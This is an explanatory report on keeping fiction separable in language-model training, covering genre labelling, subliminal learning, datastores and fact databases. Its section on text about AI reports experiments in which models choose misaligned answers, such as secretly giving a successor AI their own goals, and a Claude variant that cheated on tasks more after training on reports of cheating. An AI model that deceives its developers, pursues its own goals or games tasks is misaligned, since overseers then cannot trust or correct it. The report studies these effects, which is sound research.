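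Labeling pages instead of whole documents helps when a document mixes fiction and non-fiction. The Life of Words' *Hathi's Automatic Genre Classifier* describes a project for the HathiTrust Digital Library in which people marked the genre of individual pages to train a classifier. With labels like these, a developer could put a novel's historical preface in the non-fiction source and its chapters in the fiction source. Page labels are less useful for a memoir in which invented dialogue and real events share a paragraph. The developer could leave such books out of training, or treat them as a third source that is on only when both others are.

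A novel mislabelled as non-fiction stays on when a user turns fiction off, while some facts from a history book mislabelled as fiction disappear. A developer can make one error rarer and the other more common by changing how confident the classifier must be before it labels a text as fiction. Someone worried about fiction leaking through would set the threshold low and accept the loss of some history. Duplicates matter too, because one mislabelled copy of *Oliver Twist* can teach a model much of what the correctly labelled copies do. Some training methods handle missing labels better than others. GRAM isolated restricted subjects better than data filtering when half the labels were missing.

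### What both sources teach

Even if every text were labelled correctly, the two sources would share much of their content. Encyclopaedias describe Sherlock Holmes, and *Mary Barton* contains some real local geography. A model trained on both sources could have learned Holmes's address in Baker Street from either.

This overlap is the basis of an argument that no clean switch is possible. If the model can still give the address with fiction off, the switch has left on something learned from the stories, and if it can't, the switch has also removed something learned from the encyclopaedias.

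A reference model retrained without fiction would still learn the address from encyclopaedias, so the model with fiction switched off should know it too. It should also treat the address as a detail from a story, as encyclopaedias do. The first editor would be content with this, since knowing about a fictional detective is different from mistaking him for a real Londoner.

The reply answers the argument, but it can still be hard to make a model behave as the reference does. Suppose a model trained on both sources gives the right address 90 per cent of the time, one trained only on non-fiction 70 per cent and one trained only on fiction 80 per cent. Switching fiction off should then lower accuracy by 20 percentage points, and switching non-fiction off should lower it by 10. The two drops add up to only 30 points because each source can largely make up for the loss of the other.

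A two-way switch with separate modules therefore has to store the address twice, but ordinary training does little to produce the second copy. Once the fiction module predicts the address well, the loss is low, and the non-fiction module receives little gradient from which to learn it. Switching fiction off could then remove the address even though non-fiction also contains it. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the fiction module inactive while the model trains on non-fiction, so that the other parameters have to learn the address.

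Matching the reference will not satisfy everyone who asks for a source to be switched off. A novelist who doesn't want a model to know the plot of a book gains little if the model can still learn it from reviews. Defining the source to include reviews and plot summaries as well as the novel fixes this, but the reference then has to leave them out too, and the non-fiction source loses a little literary criticism.

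### Facts that a model can work out

A model can also infer a withheld fact that none of the remaining texts states. Suppose one review of a novel mentions that its heroine was born in the year of the Great Fire of London, and another mentions that she marries at 22. A model trained on the reviews and on ordinary history could infer that the wedding is in about 1688, though only the novel gives the date.

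The experiments described earlier are only partly relevant here. The gain that Kirchenbauer and colleagues found on events left out of training did not come from this kind of inference, because the model had no clues about those events to combine. The partial recovery of deleted facts in *When Forgotten Facts Return* was closer to it, but that paper used simple models, which are weak evidence of how much a large language model could reconstruct.

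A reader of Roland and colleagues' post about GRAM asked whether separating knowledge remains useful once models can derive whatever is missing. Someone replied that data filtering faces the same question, and argued that both methods would still help. A model without virology might have to take in millions of tokens on the subject before it could derive anything dangerous. That would take computation, and a company hosting the model could notice and intervene. Such monitoring would not help if the clues the model needed were already in its training text rather than in the prompt.

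Invented facts should be harder than scientific facts to infer from the texts that remain after a source is switched off. The facts of virology have consequences in medicine and chemistry, so a capable model might reconstruct some of them from medical and chemical texts, but nothing in medicine or geography implies whom a heroine marries. A model can infer such a detail only from texts that draw on the novel, such as reviews and study guides, and a developer could prevent most of these inferences by moving those texts into the fiction source. The style and structure of novels are easier to infer, since memoirs and newspaper features use many of the same techniques. The retrained reference could draw the same inferences from the same texts, so a switched-off model that draws them has not failed the comparison.

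### Text written by other models

Many language models are trained on novels, and some of the text they write ends up in the training data of later models. An article about the plague by one of these models may repeat Defoe's inventions as facts, and a genre classifier would probably label it non-fiction. Developers also train models on model-written text deliberately, as in distillation, where they train a *student* model on the outputs of a *teacher* model to pass on the teacher's abilities.

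Checking the text for invented events would catch some of this influence, but research on *subliminal learning* suggests that a teacher can also pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to them. In the basic experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a teacher that it is obsessed with cats and then ask it to continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a student on these numbers, and the student sometimes begins to name cats as its favourite animal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model.

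In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much this relationship matters. They trained small teacher models to prefer a particular animal, then fine-tuned student models on filtered numbers that the teachers generated. Control students were trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table gives the share of students that assigned the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the typical increase among those students. Pythia and OLMo are two families of open models.

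| Relationship between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights but different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect was much weaker between different models, but in every case it occurred more often than chance would explain. The fourth row comes closest to pairing a teacher trained on novels with a student that was not, although fiction was not the only difference between their training corpora.

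Filtering the text more strictly might not stop the transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the sequences with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher began a sequence with each number. Pythia students still showed 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect, and OLMo students 5 to 36 per cent. In another experiment, the students generated their own text and were trained on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each next token. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it when teacher and student came from the same model. The effect also appeared when the researchers updated all of a student's weights, which counts against the claim in the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

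None of these experiments tested whether a student can learn the plot or style of a novel this way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that both abilities and preferences can pass between models. It also notes that when a teacher prefers owls, researchers cannot tell whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept of an owl. Tang and colleagues mostly used models with 160 million parameters and fine-tuned the students on a teacher's output alone, whereas in pretraining that output would be one part of a much larger mixture. For a fiction switch, articles that openly repeat invented events are probably a bigger source of leakage than hidden signals in numbers.

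Hidden transfer matters more if a developer uses a model with fiction on to write training text for the same model's core. The teacher and student then share many of their weights, which is close to the condition in which Tang and colleagues found the strongest transfer. Generating the text with fiction off would reduce the risk.

Comparing the switched-off model with a retrained reference can miss both kinds of leakage. If both models train on the same model-written articles, both will learn whatever those articles carry over from novels, and the switch will appear to work. A developer who wants "off" to cover this influence has to leave the articles out of the reference as well, which requires knowing which texts a model wrote and what that model was trained on. This information is usually missing for ordinary web pages. Using only non-fiction from before language models were widely used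 would avoid the problem, but the model would lack recent facts.

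## What fiction contributes to a model

Experiments that vary the training text can show what a user would lose by switching fiction off. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that fiction mainly teaches a model to handle dialogue and characters, and adds little to its scores on general tests. Fiction's effect on a model's behavior is less clear, because the main experiment on this mixed fiction with other text.

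### What novels changed in BERT

BERT, a language model that Google developed in 2018, predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Google trained it on Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels that includes a lot of romance and fantasy. To find out what the novels contributed, Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trained two new versions on 2 billion words each, one entirely from Wikipedia and the other with 1.5 billion words from Wikipedia and 500 million from novels.

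The researchers kept a tenth of the articles and novels out of training and took 100-word passages from that tenth. They hid each word in turn and had both models guess it.

| Test | Trained on Wikipedia only | Trained on Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, words guessed correctly | 65% | 63% |
| Wikipedia, loss | 1.72 | 1.88 |
| Novels, words guessed correctly | 54% | 66% |
| Novels, loss | 2.38 | 1.66 |

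The two models' losses on novels differ by about one bit per word, so the model trained on novels typically gave the right word about twice the probability that the other model did.

The Wikipedia-only model is nearly a retrained reference for the second model, that is, the same model trained without fiction. If the second model had a fiction switch, turning it off should lower accuracy on novels from 66 per cent to about 54, and might raise accuracy on Wikipedia slightly. The Wikipedia-only model is two points more accurate on Wikipedia, but part of that gap is probably because it trained on a third more Wikipedia text. A true reference would have trained only on the second model's 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia.

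Even on Wikipedia, the model trained on novels did better than the other model on a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "him", "know" and "want", and words for what might happen, such as "could" and "would". The words on which it did worst relative to the other model included the names "michelle" and "ronnie". Roland and So point out that a pronoun refers to someone the text has already introduced, and argue that novels helped the model keep track of people. But 100-word passages can't show whether it could do so over a chapter, and the argument doesn't explain why the improved words also include "scorer" and the euro sign. Wikipedia contains little conversation, so interview transcripts or online forums might have taught the model "you" and "want" just as well. Roland and So ask how novels compare with newspapers and Reddit, but their experiment compares them only with Wikipedia.

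The researchers also generated sentences by repeatedly hiding random words and letting the model fill them in. About half of the Wikipedia-only model's sentences read like the writing of what Roland and So call a "gentleman scientist", concerned with government and natural history. The rest resembled a database of chart positions and sports fixtures. With novels in the training text, about half of the sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described what characters did or thought, as in "he wrapped his other arm around her and let the plane fly". Novels made up only a quarter of this model's training text, yet about three-quarters of its sentences read like fiction, perhaps partly because novels tend to have short sentences. Still, switching fiction on or off would probably change such a model's usual style much more than its accuracy on encyclopaedia articles.

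Finally, Roland and So ranked passages from the unseen novels by how much training on other novels had improved BERT's predictions, and examined the top passage from each of fifty authors. Every passage showed several characters talking, thinking or touching, and nearly all came from a turning point in the plot. In a romance by Christina Tetreault, for example, a man clenches his jaw and a woman infers that he wants to argue. Roland and So conclude that BERT learned how characters judge each other's intentions. But popular novels are full of such scenes, so testing this conclusion requires a comparison with the passages where predictions improved least.

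BERT is also very small by current standards. A model trained on trillions of tokens of web text learns from plenty of dialogue outside fiction, so switching fiction off might change it less.

### Books and general ability

*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment that compared fiction with non-fiction in a larger model. Norway's government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on Norwegian and other text, excluding books and newspapers still under publishers' control. They then trained one copy of the model further on 117,000 works of fiction and another on 360,000 works of non-fiction, for the same number of steps. The table gives the scores on nine groups of tests, each out of 100.

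| Skill | Before | After fiction | After non-fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | 74.2 | 76.3 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 33.7 | 31.8 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.9 | 41.4 | 40.7 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 41.2 | 52.5 |
| Summarisation | 32.5 | 28.4 | 29.5 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
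| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.1 |
| Total | 414.0 | 408.2 | 427.4 |

Fiction lowered the total by 1.4 per cent, while non-fiction raised it by 3.2 per cent. Both lowered the scores for reading comprehension, summarisation and translation. The whole gap between the totals comes from two skills, Norwegian language and fairness and truthfulness. Norwegian language covers grammar, commas and idioms. Fairness and truthfulness combines tests for social bias with questions about common misconceptions, so it is unclear from the combined score which of the two got worse. Fiction helped most with variation and readability, which measures how repetitive a model's writing is and how long its words and sentences are. With fiction, the score for this skill was 64.3, the highest of any model in the experiment.

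Several design features make the overall loss hard to interpret. The starting model had already seen some fiction, because it had trained on out-of-copyright books, including some from Project Gutenberg. The fiction collection was less than half the size of the non-fiction one, so the model went through each novel more than twice as often as each non-fiction book. Translated books produced almost the same total as fiction, 409.5, and if many of the novels were translations, that could explain part of the result. The tests also left out most of what people value in fiction, and De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing and of how well models understand plots.

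How much a model loses when a source is switched off probably also depends on how much else it has learned. When de la Rosa and colleagues added all the protected books and newspapers, the total rose by 28 points in a model trained from scratch, but by less than 3 points in one that started from Mistral 7B, which had already been trained on a large amount of mostly English text.

*Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) describes attempts to make a trained model unlearn one kind of text at a time. After unlearning books, the model scored 46.7 on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, compared with 57 to 65 after unlearning several other kinds of text. Unlearning books also cut its score to almost zero on ReCoRD, a reading test based on news articles. But unlearning code in the programming language C cut the ReCoRD score to 1.6, compared with 32 after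 unlearning scientific papers. C code is hardly relevant to understanding news, so the unlearning procedure itself probably did much of the damage.

*Stacked from One* (2026) describes a way to let a model take in more text at once, and compares training with and without Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books. Models trained without Books3 had higher perplexity on long texts. The paper suggests that books help because professional writers produce well-structured text with few errors. This comparison is the closest of these experiments to a test of long-range coherence, but a model can predict a long text well without being able to write a coherent one.

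Books3 also contains more non-fiction than fiction. Roland and So cite a count by the journalist Alex Reisner, in which only about a third of some 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. Most of the 170,000 came from Books3. Histories and biographies are long and well structured too, so a model might keep much of this benefit with fiction switched off. None of these experiments had readers judge stories written by the models, the comparison that would matter most to the editor working on a novel.

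### An experiment with text about AI

Fiction may also affect how a model behaves. Many stories feature machines that deceive or turn on their makers, and a model told to act as an AI assistant might imitate them. The researcher Alex Turner wrote about this possibility in 2025 under the name *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend. His hypothesis covers any text in which AI behaves badly, including research papers and news reports.

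Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. The four main models differed in what they learned about AI:

- The unfiltered model trained on the web text as it was.
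- For the filtered model, the researchers removed most text about AI, along with text about other intelligent beings that do harm. This took out 9.3 per cent of the web text, which they replaced by repeating other documents.
- A third model trained on the unfiltered text plus invented documents in which an AI behaves badly, which made up about 1 per cent of its training text.
- The fourth was the same as the third, except that the AI in the invented documents behaves well.

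The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own. Of these, 2,671 questions came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the invented documents described the same scenarios as these questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

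All four models also went through the same post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. It used 2.15 million example conversations and about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. In the tests after post-training, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training text | Matched questions, before post-training | Matched questions, after | Textbook questions, before | Textbook questions, after |
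|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 33.5% | 39.6% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 27.7% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 50.8% | 20.9% | 40.1% | 14.5% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9.2% | 9.3% | 5.9% | 7.1% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, cutting the rate on the matched questions from 45 to 9 per cent, where it stayed after post-training. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the unfiltered model's 45 per cent shows little preference between the answers. The model trained on these documents also did well on the textbook questions, so it had not simply memorised answers, although those questions covered similar themes, such as deception and the pursuit of power.

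Documents about badly behaved AI had a less consistent effect. They raised the rate of misaligned answers on the matched questions by 6 percentage points before post-training, but after post-training the model did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. Timing seems to matter, because a model that met these documents only during midtraining chose the misaligned answer 67 per cent of the time before post-training and 42 per cent afterwards.

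The documents about well-behaved AI improved the model's behavior, but its average score on seven tests of general ability fell by about 4 percentage points. Further training on code and multiple-choice questions left the misalignment rates roughly unchanged, but training on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four models give harmful answers on other subjects. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

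### How much of that text was fiction

The invented documents took six forms: research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, passages from science fiction thrillers and film summaries. Tice and colleagues don't report how many documents took each form, so the share of fiction is unknown. Only the thriller passages are clearly fiction by genre. Film summaries would normally count as non-fiction, as reviews do, although these films did not exist. If the documents were sorted by truth instead, nearly all of them would count as fiction, since even the news articles described invented companies and events.

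The filter removed non-fiction as well as fiction. It removed any document that named a fictional machine such as HAL 9000, contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "large language models", or paired a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills" or "dangerous". Much of the removed text was technical documents, articles and essays about science, software, biology or the military. The fall from 45 to 31 per cent therefore measures the effect of removing text about AI, most of which would remain if only fiction were switched off.

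A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing fiction. The researchers added only stories to filtered models during midtraining. One set was out-of-copyright fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified by a special symbol. Both sets lowered misalignment much less than the main documents did. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because much of the text in stories is about scenery, plot and other characters, and because these stories rarely involved the high-stakes decisions in the test questions. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the story form from that of the subject.

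*Special Persona Training*, a progress report from the project behind the stories about the virtuous being, is also more pessimistic about whether fiction can efficiently give an AI a good character. It says the stories were probably too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough to train a model well.

### Whether stories of bad AI shape models

Some readers of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* complained that publishing stories about dangerous AI could help to bring it about. The group's essay *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values compared with post-training. For example, Anthropic's Claude acts like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be, not like the Terminator. It also seems to share its developers' interest in animal welfare, which most internet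 text doesn't reflect. The essay argues that unwanted habits such as flattery also come mostly from what post-training rewarded.

The group expected post-training to matter more as developers used a growing share of their computation to have models practise hard problems. They thought this practice could teach a model to pursue success and treat rules as obstacles, whatever stories it had learned from. They said they knew of no formal argument linking the share of computation to the share of influence on a model's values.

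The essay also discusses a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained Claude on invented articles and blog posts reporting that it constantly cheated on tasks. This version cheated more than one trained on reports of good behaviour, but even simple post-training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the effect. The group concludes that such reports become self-fulfilling only when they are very prominent in training and developers do little to correct the result. One reader objected that a model might still imitate characters from its training text in situations that post-training did not cover.

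Tice and colleagues' results partly support Turner's hypothesis. Text about AI in pretraining changed their models' choices, and the benefit of documents about well-behaved AI lasted through post-training. The evidence that ordinary text about AI does lasting harm is weaker. Filtering out that text lowered misalignment on the matched questions by 14 points before post-training but by only 6 afterwards. Extra documents about bad AI caused a lasting increase in misalignment only when added late in training, which fits the AI Futures Project's point about prominence.

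The experiment did not fully test the group's claim about post-training, though. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic text and dangerous requests, whereas the questions were about deception and seeking power. The experiment also left out the practice on hard problems that the AI Futures Project expects to matter most. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size trained without the invented documents, chose the misaligned answer on only 7.7 per cent of the matched questions. Its pretraining also differed, so post-training may not fully explain the low rate, but a model can evidently reach such a rate without the invented documents.

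The dispute lacks the comparison most relevant to a fiction switch, which is between one model's answers with fiction on and off. Turning fiction off would remove novels about murderous computers but keep the reviews, news reports and research papers that discuss them. It would also remove stories about helpful robots, so the model could end up behaving better or worse. With a reliable switch, researchers could test this by asking the model the same questions in both settings.

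## Keeping a source in a store outside the weights

The strictest way to keep fiction separable is never to train the model on it. The developer trains the weights on other text and puts the novels in a *datastore*, a searchable collection that the model consults while it runs. To switch fiction off, the software skips or deletes the novels' entries. The weights don't need to change, because they never depended on the novels. The drawback is that when fiction is on, looking things up in novels is a poor substitute for training on them.

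### Predicting a word from similar passages

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced the main method, the nearest-neighbour language model, in *Generalization through Memorization*. To build the store, the developer runs a trained model once over the novels without changing its weights. At each position, the software saves the vector the model computed for the text so far (the key) and the token that came next (the value). A novel of 100,000 tokens produces about 100,000 entries.

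When the model later generates text, the software takes its vector for the current context and finds the stored keys closest to it (1,024 of them in the original experiments). The next tokens of these neighbours form a probability distribution in which closer neighbours count for more:

p_store(w) = (sum of e^(−d) over neighbours followed by w) / (sum of e^(−d) over all neighbours),

where d is the squared distance between a neighbour's key and the current vector. The software then mixes this distribution with the model's own:

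p(w) = λ p_store(w) + (1 − λ) p_model(w).

The developer chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1, by trying several values on held-out text.

In an invented example, the first editor's draft reads "In 1665 the carts took the dead to", λ is 0.25 and the search returns three neighbours. Two come from Defoe's novel, at distances 1 and 2, and continue with "Aldgate". The third, at distance 2, comes from a burial register and continues with "Finsbury". Their weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.135, so "Aldgate" gets 0.503/0.638 of the store's probability, or 0.79. When the editor switches fiction off, the next two closest entries replace Defoe's. Both are at distance 3, one from a history that continues with "Finsbury" and one from a letter that continues with "Westminster".

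| Next word | Model alone | Store, fiction on | Combined, fiction on | Store, fiction off | Combined, fiction off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldgate | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Finsbury | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Westminster | 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The most likely word changes from "Aldgate" to "Finsbury". "Aldgate" still has a probability of 0.15 because the weights learned something about it from non-fiction, as a retrained reference model would have.

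A simpler method searches for whole passages and puts them in the prompt, before the user's text. Developers can again switch off novels by leaving them out of the search, and the method works with any model, including one whose internal vectors they cannot see. But a retrieved passage affects the output only as far as the model uses it, whereas the nearest-neighbour method changes the probabilities directly. Developers also usually add retrieval to a model already trained on all the sources. Leaving novels out of the search then does little, because, as *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, deleting an external record does not remove what the weights contain.

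### How far a store can replace training

Letting a model search a store of text can work better than training it on that text, if the model already handles that kind of text well. Khandelwal and colleagues trained one model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and another on nearly 3 billion. On unseen articles, the first model had a perplexity of 19.59 and the second 15.17. When the first model could search a store made from the second model's training data, its perplexity fell to 13.73, lower than the second model's.

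The method worked less well on novels. The researchers took a model trained only on Wikipedia and gave it a store made from BookCorpus, the collection of novels that Google used for BERT. Perplexity on unseen books fell from 34.84 to 20.47, but a model trained on the novels reached 11.89. Converted to loss, these figures are 3.55, 3.02 and 2.48, so the store provided about half the benefit of training. The best value of λ was 0.65, which means the store contributed most of the combined model's prediction. When the store and the weights came from the same Wikipedia text, the best value was 0.25.

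In *SILO Language Models* (2023), Min, Gururangan and colleagues used the method to manage copyright risk. They assembled the Open License Corpus, 228 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text, and trained three models of 1.3 billion parameters on different parts of it. They put riskier text, such as copyrighted books and news, only in the store. Most of their experiments used a model trained on about 100 billion tokens, of which 59 per cent was computer code and 27 per cent legal text. They compared it with Pythia, a model of similar size trained on the Pile, which includes much of the riskier text.

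The table gives perplexities for some of the eight kinds of text tested. Each store held up to about a billion tokens of the same kind of text as the test set.

| Test text | SILO's weights alone | With passages in the prompt | With nearest neighbours | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 33.7 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
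| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Average of all eight | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, nearest-neighbour retrieval closed about 90 per cent of the gap to Pythia, and putting passages in the prompt closed 27 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is generous because SILO's easy wins over Pythia on news, emails and clinical notes offset weaker results elsewhere. Those wins are probably due in part to the set phrases that such texts repeat. On Books3, nearest-neighbour retrieval closed only 28 per cent of the gap, the smallest share of the eight datasets.

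Min and colleagues found that perplexity fell steadily as the stores grew, and suggested that larger stores could close the remaining gaps. Another of their experiments makes this less certain for fiction. A nearest-neighbour model uses a network both to find similar contexts and to make a prediction of its own. Replacing SILO's network with Pythia's helped only a little for the search but a lot for the prediction. The main problem was evidently that SILO's weights were bad at predicting a kind of text they had barely trained on.

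SILO separates books by copyright status rather than genre. Its training text included 2.9 billion tokens of out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, many of them novels, so emptying the store would leave what the model learned from novelists such as Defoe in the weights. A developer who wanted to switch off fiction would have to move those novels into the store too, which would make the weights even less useful to the second editor.

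### Removing Harry Potter

Min and colleagues also tested what happens when an author withdraws books from the store. They measured perplexity on each of the seven Harry Potter novels in turn, using a store of about a billion tokens from Books3. The store never included the novel under test, and they compared results when it contained the other six novels and when it contained none of the series.

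| Model | Average perplexity on the seven novels |
|---|---|
| SILO's weights alone | 17.4 |
| With a store that includes the other six novels | 12.9 |
| With a store that excludes the series | 16.5 |
| Pythia | 10.1 |

The other six novels helped with invented names and recurring details. For a sentence in the sixth book about a mass breakout from Azkaban, the wizards' prison, the search found a sentence in the fourth book about a character being sent there. Removing the series from the store eliminated four-fifths of the store's benefit. The remaining improvement, from 17.4 to 16.5, presumably came from other books in the store, so it doesn't suggest that the deletion failed.

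### Moving facts into a database

SILO keeps a source out of training altogether. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) describes a *limited memory language model*, which does train on the source, but in a way meant to keep the source's facts out of the weights.

Before training, a separate language model goes through the text and picks out facts that fit the pattern of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, date of birth, 15 August 1769. It puts each one in a database and inserts a lookup into the text just before the value appears. Training then uses the usual loss with one change:

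L = −Σ mₜ ln p(token t | tokens so far),

where mₜ is 0 for the values that a lookup returns and 1 for almost everything else. The model gets no reward for predicting Napoleon's date of birth unaided. It learns to write the lookup and copy the answer into the sentence. About 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia yielded 54.6 million facts.

To test deletion, Zhao and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. They deleted the database entries behind 5 per cent of the questions and left the weights unchanged. A statistical test did not detect a difference between the model's behaviour on those questions and that of a reference model trained without them, though this doesn't prove there is none. The model's other abilities did not suffer, whereas a leading method that unlearns by further training reduced the model's general usefulness.

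In a stronger 2026 version, *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues replaced the fixed pattern with free-form snippets of text and let the model search with its internal vector instead of writing out a query. Their largest database had 2.2 billion entries. With a smaller database of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, a model with 360 million parameters answered 21.7 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, a hard test of factual knowledge. An ordinary model trained on the same text answered 1.3 per cent. The researchers report that the higher score is similar to that of GPT-4o mini, a commercial model from OpenAI. The system also passed the TOFU test when entries were deleted. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) describes a related design that directs information about individual training examples into an external memory, so that deleting a key removes the information stored under it.

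These designs are poorly suited to fiction, because they leave only the values of facts out of the loss and train the weights on the rest of each sentence as usual. If a user switched fiction off in a model trained this way on novels, the model would lose a detective's address but keep what it had learned about dialogue and pace. The first editor might accept that, since invented facts are the main worry, but someone honouring a novelist's licence could not.

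Some facts also never reach the database. In a check of 25 Wikipedia documents, Feldman and colleagues' software missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6 per cent. Missed facts train the weights like any other text. If the same rate held for a corpus that yields 2.2 billion entries, the software would miss tens of millions of facts, though many would repeat facts it found elsewhere.

### What survives a deletion

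For a store like SILO's, deletion comes very close to exact removal. Adding novels to the store doesn't change the weights, so a model whose novel entries have been deleted should behave exactly like one that never had them. However, developers tune λ and the number of neighbours on particular text, and if that text included novels, the settings still reflect them after deletion. The search software also groups and compresses keys using patterns learned from a sample of the store, which may include fiction. Neither effect is likely to matter much, and a developer can avoid both by giving each source its own index and settings. Separate indexes also let a developer cover all 128 combinations of seven sources with seven stores, instead of training a model for each combination.

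Leftover copies are a more practical risk. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* describes systems that cache retrieved passages or finished answers, so a deleted record can remain in a cache or a replica. Turning fiction off therefore requires clearing those copies too.

Deleting single facts from a database is harder than deleting a whole source. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) ran 12,228 tests on the publicly released model from Zhao and colleagues. They asked about each fact with the database intact, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and lookups disabled. With lookups disabled, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11 per cent of the time. With lookups enabled, it gave the deleted answer 0.7 per cent of the time using the original database and 13.6 per cent of the time using small databases that the researchers had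 filled with paraphrases. For instance, after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model found Washington under "seat of government".

The 13.6 per cent is substantial, since the model had answered only about a third of those questions correctly before the deletion. But a source switch would not fail in quite this way, because it deletes every entry from the novels, including paraphrases, and should leave entries from encyclopaedias, which the reference would also have. The database needs to record where each entry came from. If it merges a fact found in both a novel and an encyclopaedia into one entry, it must list both sources, or switching fiction off will remove a fact that the non-fiction also contains.

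The figure of 0.11 per cent may understate how much the weights store. When Raeesi and Roed disabled lookups, the model received the word "unknown" in place of an answer, and it may have just continued the text from that word. Feldman and colleagues prevented their model from attempting lookups, so it had to answer from its weights. The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of an ordinary model trained on the same text.

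| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, no lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general trivia | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA, little-known subjects | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| T-REx, completing factual statements | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore, accuracy of biographies | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Without lookups, the model scored half as high as the ordinary model on trivia but almost as high on little-known subjects, and it wrote more accurate biographies. Some correct answers must be good guesses, such as a nationality inferred from a name. Others may be facts that the training failed to keep out, and Zhao and colleagues accept that some knowledge stays in the weights. The two experiments used different models and questions, so their results do not contradict each other. A relearning test would help show how much knowledge the weights still hold.

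### What a store cannot supply

Looking up similar passages helps a model recall things more than it helps it reason. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested this in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* by adding stores to three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A store of Wikipedia, news and reviews lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text for all three models. Stores often helped with simple tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive, but the models did slightly worse with them on most reasoning tests. For a question about which actor had appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*, the search found actors from the first series but could not combine two passages to identify the one who was in both.

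The researchers then changed the search so that the right answer was always among the neighbours it returned. One model's score on such two-step questions rose from 25 to 50 per cent, so it still failed half the time. Novels can require similar reasoning, since a scene in chapter twenty may depend on a promise in chapter two and a lie in chapter nine.

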